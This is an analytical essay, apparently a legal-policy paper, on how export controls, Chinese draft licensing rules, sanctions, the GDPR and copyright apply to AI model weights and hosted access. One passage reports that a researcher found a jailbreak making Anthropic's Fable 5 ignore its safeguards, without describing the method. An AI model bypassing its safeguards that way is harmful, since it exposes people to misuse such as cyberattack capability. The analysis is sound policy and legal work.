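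Instead, the company posts the same file on the hub in Virginia. Every download from abroad would be an export from the United States, whatever the developer's nationality, if published weights were not excluded. Because they are excluded, the answer to the second question is no, and the programmer in São Paulo, the criminals in Malaysia and the hub itself need no licence. The programmer's fine-tuning doesn't change this, since five million tokens of additional training take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly an eight-millionth of the limit for derivatives, and the programmer publishes the result anyway.

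The release would also have loosened the control on American companies. If matching Tern by published methods takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, an American company whose closed model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ would no longer have needed a licence to export its weights.

### From "not enforced" to rescinded

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the new administration was dropping the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that Commerce "has rescinded" it, and many later accounts repeat this. Rozenshtein (2026) instead writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that President Trump rescinded it immediately on his return to office in January 2025.

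The announcement did not legally rescind the rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS promised to publish a rescission notice in the Federal Register, tell its enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime, and write a replacement later. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, likewise describes the announcement as a statement of non-enforcement and of a planned rescission.

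The formal rescission notice took another eighteen months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a BIS rule, mainly about remote use of advanced chips, rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule with effect from 19 November 2026 and deleted ECCN 4E091 and section 734.9(l). Until then, a company that exported covered weights without a licence was violating a rule that had not been formally rescinded, and had only the government's assurance that it would face no consequences. The law firm Pillsbury writes that companies had to decide how much of that risk to accept.

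### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce first used export controls to cut off access to an AI model on 12 June 2026, when entry 4E091 was still in the regulations but unenforced. That day, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

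The dispute began after someone found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way to make the model ignore its safeguards. The finder was reportedly a researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about these before the release, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. Commerce did not have to prove its version of the disputed facts to anyone before the letter took effect.

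Commerce cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in an article on Mondaq. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Those services might well want an attack tool, but it is hard to see how this ground supports a rule that also shut out civilians in countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown calls the rule's worldwide scope unprecedented.

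A second letter, on 26 June, eased the restriction on Mythos 5. Reddie cites a report that it opened the model to major American companies and government agencies, while Anthropic described the recipients more narrowly, as a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The passage Reddie quotes from the letter lifts the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement stayed in place for all other foreign persons. The letter did not ease the restriction on Fable 5, but *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, in the National Law Review, reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. In July, Mythos 5 was still open only to approved American institutions.

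That last restriction goes further than export law requires, since a company needs no export licence to serve American citizens at home. It must stem from either an understanding between Anthropic and the government or the company's difficulty in telling its users apart. National Law Review adds that nothing about the affair appeared in the Federal Register, so other developers had no published standard to follow.

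### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, the model's outputs, and access to the running model.

The weights fit the regulations best because they are a file that someone can send. But Anthropic's weights never left its servers, so controlling them would have affected only the foreign employees who work with them directly. Enforcing entry 4E091 would not have achieved what the letter did either, because the entry did not restrict remote use and exempted most deemed exports to a company's own staff.

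A model's outputs do cross the border, and if they include instructions for developing a controlled item, such as certain intrusion software, those instructions could themselves be "technology." This theory would support a control on particular kinds of answers. As Harvard Law Review objects, however, Commerce's letter named the two models rather than any outputs, and did not say which controlled items the outputs might help develop. Most of what Fable 5 wrote was unrelated to controlled items. To justify a complete ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

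The letter in fact cut off access, and on this point the government's own past statements count against the government. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In 2016 it added that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS did not already have that power. Courts tend to be wary of drawing conclusions from bills that have not become law, so the advisory opinions are better evidence.

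Commerce's best reply is probably that access lets users extract part of the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that, for ordinary software, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is good but imperfect, because it only covers releases inside the country. Sending object code abroad can still be an export, but the recipient then gets a copy of the program, whereas Fable's users never received a copy.

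Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have used section 734.7, on the ground that Fable 5 was widely available. This argument seems weaker, because anyone outside the company could buy the model's answers but not obtain the model itself.

The argument that access is not an export looks stronger under the existing texts. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made that argument in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. The government has meanwhile gone further in controlling access. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for some remote use of advanced chips, again without a new statute, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS clearly has the authority for all of it.

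### Why no such letter could stop a download

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, at about the time Anthropic's models became unavailable. Its weights are open, and its licence lets anyone copy and change it. Commerce could not have forced its withdrawal in the same way, because BIS can send an "is informed" letter only about an item that is subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. A letter would also have had little effect, since Z.ai could close only its hosted service, whereas Anthropic could cut off every user of Fable 5 from its own servers.

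American export law therefore has the most effect on models that someone still controls. The government had weak legal grounds for treating access to Fable 5 as an export, but Anthropic, an American company that could shut off access, complied within hours. With published weights, the government lacks the legal power to restrict exports, and no one can shut off access. Foreign customers have noticed this difference. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that if the United States could turn off the switch "from one day to the next", it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies. National Law Review reports that Chinese models account for about 61% of the tokens processed by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. These models are also cheaper, so the figure does not show that users choose them because they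 fear a shutdown.

Commerce would have a better chance of controlling weights before they are published. An American developer's unpublished weights are subject to the EAR, and BIS could send the developer a letter requiring a licence to export them. It is less clear whether BIS could forbid the developer to publish them, because publication takes weights outside the regulations and a ban would raise free-speech objections. BIS could try to exclude powerful weights from the exemption in section 734.7, as it has done for some encryption software. That would give it authority over American developers and hubs, but not over copies already abroad.

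American export controls are harder to apply to a Chinese developer, even before publication. Without section 734.9(l), unpublished weights on a server in Shanghai are generally not subject to American export law, even if the company trained them on American-designed chips. Moonshot and Z.ai decide in China whether to publish, and only the Chinese government can require them to apply for a licence first.

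## China's proposed export licensing and foreign restrictions on Chinese models

On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed requiring a licence to export advanced AI models. Announcement 48, which the Ministry of Commerce issued with the Ministry of Science and Technology, would add these models to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which dates from 2001. The additions are still a draft, but a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect on 16 October.

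### Prohibited and restricted technology

The draft has 40 entries: 23 for AI, 12 for solar power and five for biomedicine. Companies may not export prohibited technology and need a licence to export restricted technology. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six prohibited and 17 restricted entries for AI (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026).

For technology already in the catalogue, a company must apply to the provincial commerce department before it signs a contract, and science officials review the technology, according to *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025), a legal guide on Mondaq. If they approve, the company signs and then applies again for the licence. Few companies had done this by 2025, partly because the catalogue's entries were hard to interpret. The entry on personalised recommendations, for example, could cover algorithms that many internet companies use. The Straits Times' *China plans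 AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok.

One prohibited entry covers AI that generates malicious code and keeps altering it to avoid detection. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban applies only above certain technical thresholds, and only to technology that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Other prohibited entries cover high-performance agents for use in such systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would be restricted rather than prohibited, since defenders need it too.

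The ban clearly covers a program built to produce malware, but it is less clear whether a general programming model that can also write malware is covered. The distinction matters greatly to a company that wants to publish weights, because prohibited technology cannot be licensed at all.

### Three tests for a large model

The main entry for large models covers the weights (also called parameters), key checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training or running the model more efficiently. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the entry applies to any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or has reached a "global leading" level of capability.

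The compute threshold is the same as in the former American entry, ECCN 4E091. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. This test therefore covered no released Chinese model on 20 October.

The size test covered four models: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Chinese developers, who are short of chips, often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model processes each token. The size test therefore covers models that the compute test misses. China Telecom's open-weight Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion weights but uses only 17 billion at a time, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). At six operations per active weight per token, it would have to train on about 980 trillion tokens to reach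 10²⁶ operations. Its total size is also only a seventh of the size test's threshold.

DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had no models above two trillion weights in October, though each had one near or above one trillion. A developer can stay just under that two-trillion threshold, but doing so will mean giving up more as models grow. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion weights.

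A model is "global leading" if it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else, and the draft does not specify whose ranking counts. Several Chinese models probably qualify on usage alone, given their large share of the traffic on OpenRouter. GLM-5.3 is too small for the size test but might qualify as global leading for its cyber ability, depending on how many closed models rank above it. A developer can't know a model's ranking before outsiders have tried it. However, a company that first offers the model on its own servers, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, will have some results before it publishes the weights.

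The Straits Times reads the entry more narrowly, reporting that a model needs a licence only if it was trained on "important data", a category one step below core data, and also meets the size or ranking test. ChinaTalk and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat size, compute and ranking as sufficient on their own. The law firm's reading is more convincing because it explains how the exemptions work. Training on important data is a separate ground for control, and a company is exempt from it if, for example, such data make up no more than 0.1% of the training set and the model meets several safety conditions. The firm adds that a model exempt on this ground may still need a licence under the other tests.

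Tern has about a trillion weights and took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so it is below both numerical thresholds unless the final rule also counts the operations used to train the American model it was distilled from. If Tern also used no important data, the Shanghai company would need a licence only if the model appeared on a top-ten list.

### Delivering weights and selling answers

The Ministry of Commerce told reporters that it would judge different ways of reaching foreign customers by whether restricted technology leaves China. The technology site IT之家 published the ministry's answers on 16 October.

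| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Programming interface, app, website or software subscription | Not a technology export |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Weights installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Export, ordinary licence |
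| Open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

Officials grant an automatic licence as a matter of course, so a company can export almost as soon as it files the paperwork. The ministry also promises extra help for exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization that support training, shared technology or common rules.

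China's draft is clearer than American law on remote access. Under the draft, a Chinese company could sell remote access to its best model abroad without an export licence, whereas Commerce's letter about Fable 5 treated foreign access as requiring one. The draft's exemption for lightweight versions is less clear. It would help a phone maker that builds a small model into its handsets, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to assume that every model labelled "on-device" qualifies.

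### Whether uploading weights is an export

Under American law, publishing weights takes them outside the export regulations. The Chinese exclusion is narrower. It covers only technology that has "already" entered the public domain, so it does not cover a model that a company is about to upload. The promise of an automatic licence for open-source releases also suggests that the ministry regards the first upload as an export, since otherwise it would need no licence. *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다*, a commentary in the Korean newspaper OhmyNews, interprets the draft this way.

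The older law applies less clearly to open releases. It defines a technology export as a transfer out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a free upload is not obviously any of these. The ordinary licensing procedure is designed for transfers with a contract and a known recipient, and a public upload has neither. Even before the draft, the guide on Mondaq said it was uncertain when sharing an AI model amounted to providing technology. If a company uploads its weights to ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba in China, the file doesn't leave the country until a foreign user downloads it, and it is unclear whether the developer, the hub or the user would then be the exporter.

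經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that, under an interim duty, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign entity become its owner or controller. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The rule on changes of control would cover a case like Manus, an agent start-up that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to a takeover by Meta in December 2025. Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed.

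An open-weight licence gives foreigners permission to use the model, so a release could count as licensing for use abroad. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. But the form requires the recipient, destination and expected value, and a company publishing free weights could not name a specific recipient or destination and would have to enter a value of zero.

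Companies have apparently registered releases anyway. On 22 October, an account belonging to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed both open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This is the best evidence that officials expect companies to register before they upload, but it is not conclusive. The report does not separate registrations for open releases from those for overseas licences, and companies may register as a precaution.

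The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal, so the registration duty remains in force and the licence requirement does not yet apply. Earlier revisions suggest the wait could be long. The ministry began consulting on battery technology in January 2025 and adopted the changes that July, and the revision it proposed in December 2022 took about a year. Weights that are public before the rule takes effect would be exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish large models quickly.

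### Openness and control in Chinese policy

The Chinese government has reasons beyond administrative convenience to make open releases easy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that open models spread Chinese technology abroad, bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also suit companies that lack the chips to train new models while serving many users. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and controllability. Webster therefore thinks the government is still weighing these goals and has not made a lasting commitment to open weights.

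He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown, because the state already monitors the domestic internet closely and the strongest models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to cause one. The draft, published two months later, fits this prediction fairly well, since it bans some offensive cyber technology outright but offers automatic licences for open releases.

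Webster also argues that the government could already stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. If so, the draft adds less power than it appears to. For open releases, it may mainly give officials advance notice and a procedure they can later tighten by withdrawing the automatic licence.

### What developers have changed

Several Chinese developers have become more cautious with their newest models. Ding and Anderson report in a November Business Standard article that Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the full version's weights.

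Ding and Anderson present these decisions as following the government's proposal, but none of the companies in their account gives it as a reason. The link is weakest for Alibaba. It had already kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max on its own servers in 2025, well before the draft, and it earns money by selling access to models that customers can't download. The draft would also have given Alibaba an automatic licence if it had wanted to publish the weights. The draft does give hosted models a small advantage, since they need no licence.

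The draft is a more plausible cause of the weaker cyber abilities. A developer could not legally publish a model that officials decided fell under the ban on malicious-code technology, so removing some of those abilities first would be a sensible precaution. But the companies had other reasons. Hackers' use of DeepSeek had become public, American companies were already restricting their strongest cyber models, and in early November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it was speeding up new safety standards. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models were approaching the point where they could do real harm. The draft may have strengthened the trend towards caution, but it did not start it. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published the weights in August, two months before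 the draft.

The reductions also may not last. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from the training data makes misuse harder but can't eliminate the risk. Users who have the weights can restore some of the lost ability by fine-tuning.

### Bans on apps and bans on weights

Foreign governments have restricted the use of Chinese models. The United States has ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, and in February 2025 Australia told its government bodies to remove DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services". Such orders do not bind private companies or citizens.

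A ban on DeepSeek's app and a ban on its weights address different risks. The app sends users' text to servers in China, where the authorities can demand access to it, and privacy regulators have acted against the company over its handling of personal data. An agency can prevent this transfer by deleting the app and blocking the company's web addresses. No text goes to China if the agency runs the weights on its own isolated machines or if an American cloud company hosts the model in the United States.

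Other risks come from the weights themselves, so running a model locally would not remove them. CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with serious security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. That tendency might matter little to an agency that uses the model only to summarise documents.

A ban on weights is also harder to enforce, because a supplier's product may be built on a derivative model with another name. The agency would have to ask its suppliers which model each product was built on and, if it doubted the answer, compare the weights. A complete ban would need an exception for testing. CAISI, which is part of a civilian department, needed the weights to run DeepSeek V4 Pro for its evaluation.

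### Sanctions and import rules

American agencies have accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models, and The Straits Times lists possible American sanctions among the pressures on the Chinese industry. The effect would depend on the type of sanction. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what others may supply to a company. Z.ai's addition to the list in January 2025 made American chips harder for it to buy, but did not stop Americans from using its models. The company went on to publish GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and by October 2026 it was offering its models through Amazon's cloud.

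The Treasury can go further and forbid Americans to deal in a foreign company's property. This would stop an American cloud company from paying Z.ai, and American customers from buying access to its servers. Whether it would stop anyone from running weights they had downloaded for free is less clear. The closest precedent is Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. The Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022 but said Americans could still copy its source code and post it online. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the parts of the program that nobody could change were not property the Treasury could block, because nobody could own or control them. Z.ai can't control published copies of its weights either, but it may still own rights in them, so a court could treat its case differently.

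The Commerce Department can also ban technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries. In 2024, it used this power to ban the sale of Kaspersky's Russian-made antivirus software in the United States and to stop the company from updating copies already installed. Unlike antivirus software, which soon becomes useless without updates, model weights keep working. The statute behind this power exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 a federal judge relied on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. The government would probably argue that weights are working software rather than information.

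A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have avoided this problem by banning imports of Chinese AI technology through a new statute. Z.ai was available on Amazon's cloud in October 2026, so no general ban was in force then. If Congress passed one, the government could enforce it against American hubs and cloud companies, which have servers and assets in the country. Detecting someone who downloaded a Chinese model from ModelScope and ran it at home would be much harder.

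## Data protection law and personal data inside a model

The web pages used to train a language model contain names, addresses, medical histories and gossip about millions of Europeans. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives those people rights over that data, and it can apply to companies with no office in Europe. If a model's weights contain personal data, so does every copy. In that case, European regulators might be able to act against a foreign open-weight model without a new ban or licensing scheme. Regulators and researchers disagree about whether weights contain personal data.

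### Who the controller is

The GDPR covers the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. Processing includes collecting, storing and passing on the data. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A controller needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the individual's own interests do not override. It must also tell people what it does with their data, correct errors and, in many cases, erase data on request. A processor, such as a cloud company, acts on a controller's instructions and has fewer duties.

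Article 3 sets the regulation's territorial reach. The regulation covers any controller or processor with an establishment in the EU if the processing is part of that establishment's activities, wherever the processing takes place. It also covers a company with no establishment in the EU if it offers goods or services to people there, even for free, or monitors their behaviour there.

The Shanghai company is the controller for Tern's training because it chose the training data, but it is doubtful that Article 3 covers it. Copying a web page about a German does not automatically count as monitoring her. Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, that depends largely on whether the company then analyses or profiles her behaviour. If the company sells a chatbot to Europeans, a regulator can argue that the training was related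 to that offer. The argument is much weaker if the company only posts free weights on an American hub, because a website does not target Europeans merely by being accessible to them, and most of the people described in the training data are not the ones who download the model.

The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) treats each phase of a model's life as separate processing with its own controller, so whoever trained a model is not automatically responsible for what its users do. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that an online marketplace was a controller for personal data in its users' advertisements, which makes it harder for the hub's operator to argue that it only stores files for others. The programmer in São Paulo is the controller for the fine-tuning, probably under Brazil's data protection law alone. Someone who runs Tern at home for private purposes is exempt.

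The criminals are controllers of the patient records they steal, but no regulator can expect them to comply with data protection law. Regulators can enforce it much more easily against the German hospitals, which generally have to report the breach to their regulator within 72 hours and risk a fine if their security was poor.

Even when the GDPR clearly applies, a regulator may be unable to collect a fine abroad. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, more than €90 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable.

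### When a model counts as anonymous

In July 2024, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg concluded in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), that weights hold no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and records statistical relations between them, so the weights contain no entry for a person that anyone could look up. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes the paper's claim that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals".

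The Hamburg authority therefore considers that merely storing a model is not processing personal data. People can still demand information, correction or deletion from whoever runs an AI system, but only for the system's inputs and outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*. If the authority is right, anyone in the EU can host Tern's weights or pass them on without GDPR duties.

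The EDPB took a different view that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator had requested. It held that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if both of the following are very unlikely:

- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
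- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

When regulators assess whether personal data can be obtained from a model, they must consider every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They look at how the developer selected and filtered the training data, how well the model withstood attacks, and whether the developer documented all this.

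The anonymity test is harder to pass for a model with published weights. The EDPB expects regulators to distinguish a model that only a company's employees can use from one open to an unknown number of people, who may use unknown methods to extract personal data. A hosted service can filter private addresses out of its answers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. The same model could therefore count as anonymous when it is offered as a hosted service but not when its weights can be downloaded.

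VISCHER takes a position between the two. It accepts that a model memorises a small amount of personal data, but treats the data as pseudonymised, with the prompt as the key. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key then depends on the application. The Court of Justice gave this approach some support in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), when it held that pseudonymised data can be personal for one holder and not for another who cannot realistically identify anyone. The European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR in November 2025. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged legislators to reject the change.

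### How much training text comes back out

Researchers have extracted personal data from open-weight models. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published, and selected passages that had an unexpectedly high probability under the model. Of 1,800 candidates, 604 were word-for-word training text. Among these, 46 named people who were not in the news and 32 contained contact details. One contained a person's address, email address and telephone number.

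People who hold the weights can also measure memorisation without generating any text, because they can read off the probability *pᵢ* that the model assigns to each token of a passage. The probability that it would produce the whole passage is the product

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured how much of various books language models had memorised. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough for that probability to exceed one half. To reach one half, the model must give each correct token an average probability of about 98.6%, since 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5. At 30% per token, it would produce the passage about once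 in 10²⁶ attempts. The models had memorised little of most other books.

A model can store only a fraction of its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. They tested much smaller models than Tern, but at that rate Tern's trillion weights could store about 450 gigabytes. Its 100 trillion training tokens come to roughly 400 terabytes of text, so it could store about a thousandth of that text. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in the training data, which puts well-known people most at risk. Information about a person mentioned once on an obscure page probably can't be recovered from the model.

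The Hamburg authority's general claim is hard to reconcile with these results. If a model can reproduce a stranger's telephone number, the number must be stored in the weights in some form, even if no single weight contains it. The authority doubted that such attacks were practical without disproportionate effort. That objection is fair for the Harry Potter test, which supplies half of each passage, but Carlini and colleagues did not need the training text to make GPT-2 output contact details.

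The EDPB's case-by-case approach fits the evidence better, and the German federal regulator, the BfDI, adopted the EDPB's reading in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025). The approach's weakness is that a failed attack proves little, because someone may find a better one after the developer has published the weights.

### Using a model that someone trained unlawfully

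If the Shanghai company had no legal basis for training Tern on the Germans' data, the effect on later users depends on which of three scenarios in the EDPB's opinion applies (Velli, 2024).

In the first scenario, the same company trains and deploys a model that still contains personal data. According to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the regulator has to decide whether training and deployment serve separate purposes and how far the original breach of data protection law affects the later use. The regulator can fine the company or require it to delete the data, which the EDPB accepts may mean deleting the whole model.

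The second scenario covers a different company, such as a German insurer that downloads Tern to answer customers' letters. The insurer is a controller in its own right. It must make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer broke the law, for instance by checking the source of the data and whether a court or regulator has already found a breach. Riskier uses require a more thorough assessment. But if the developer has not published its training data, the insurer has little to examine beyond the documentation and any summary that the EU AI Act requires.

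In the third scenario, someone makes the model anonymous before deployment. The GDPR no longer applies to running the model, though it still covers personal data that users type in, and the unlawful training does not make the later use unlawful. The Hamburg authority reaches the same result for every language model, whereas the EDPB first requires proof that the model is anonymous. Whether European users of foreign weights have to investigate the training at all therefore depends on which view prevails.

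### Erasure, correction and unlearning

Unlike a database, a model has no separate record of a person to delete. Velli notes that the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR may be technically complex to apply to models. The only certain method is to remove the person's data from the training set and retrain from scratch, which costs as much as the original training.

In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed an exact method that requires less computation than retraining the whole system. The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers by majority vote. To erase one person's record, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. This works for sorting images into categories, but much of a frontier language model's ability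 comes from training one large model on all of the data.

Developers of language models therefore use approximate unlearning, in which they train the model further to make the unwanted text less likely and penalize changes to its other answers. The model may then pass a test even though it still contains the knowledge. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that models treated with such methods kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers compressed the weights to four bits each, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed many weights so little that they rounded to the same values as the original weights did. Users of open-weight models often compress them this way, so they could accidentally restore data that was meant to be erased.

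Correcting personal data in a model is no easier. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about him but could not correct the date. People who run published weights could leave out even that block.

Once copies of a model have spread, even perfect unlearning fixes only the developer's own version. Article 17 requires a controller that has made data public to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of an erasure request. Article 19 requires the controller to notify recipients unless this is impossible or disproportionately difficult. The Shanghai company could post a notice and a corrected version on the hub, but it does not know who most of the recipients are. A European company that still had the old version might then have its own duty to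 act.

Regulators can also order a company to delete a whole model, but this is fully effective only if that company holds every copy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent.

### What regulators did about DeepSeek

Privacy regulators moved quickly against DeepSeek in 2025, but their orders concerned its app and the data that users entered. On 28 January the Italian authority asked the company what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days later the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority had a strong legal basis, because Article 3 of the GDPR covers free services offered to people in the EU. A company with a main office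 in the EU usually deals with one lead regulator, but DeepSeek had no such office, so each national authority could act on its own.

In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February on the privacy regulator's advice. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate in China without their consent, and told the company to delete the prompts. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, and the app returned in April.

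The Berlin data protection commissioner objected to DeepSeek's transfer of German users' data to China. The GDPR allows such transfers only if the data remain adequately protected, and the commissioner found that DeepSeek had not shown this, given the Chinese authorities' wide powers of access. When the company did not respond to her request to withdraw the app or meet the conditions for transfer, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June under a procedure in the Digital Services Act.

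The weights of DeepSeek-R1 remained available on Hugging Face throughout, and Microsoft had added the model to its cloud the day before the Italian order. Complaints about data transfers to China do not apply to people who run the weights themselves. To act against the weights, a regulator would have to show that they contain extractable personal data and that the GDPR covers the party it wants to sanction. European companies that deploy the model are the most realistic targets, since they are clearly subject to the GDPR and have assets a regulator can reach.

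### Importing a model trained abroad

English copyright law raises a similar question about what a set of foreign weights contains. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator published by the British company Stability AI. Getty Images, a picture agency, accused Stability of training the model on millions of its photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that any of it took place in the United Kingdom.

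Getty relied instead on the rule that a company infringes copyright if it knowingly imports an "infringing copy" of a work into the UK for business purposes. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights met this definition because making them had involved copying its photographs.

The judge accepted much of this. She held that an "article" can be intangible, and that downloading Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face to a computer in the UK counts as importing it, whoever does it. There may have been millions of such downloads. DreamStudio, a hosted service run on servers abroad, involved no import because its users never received a copy of the model.

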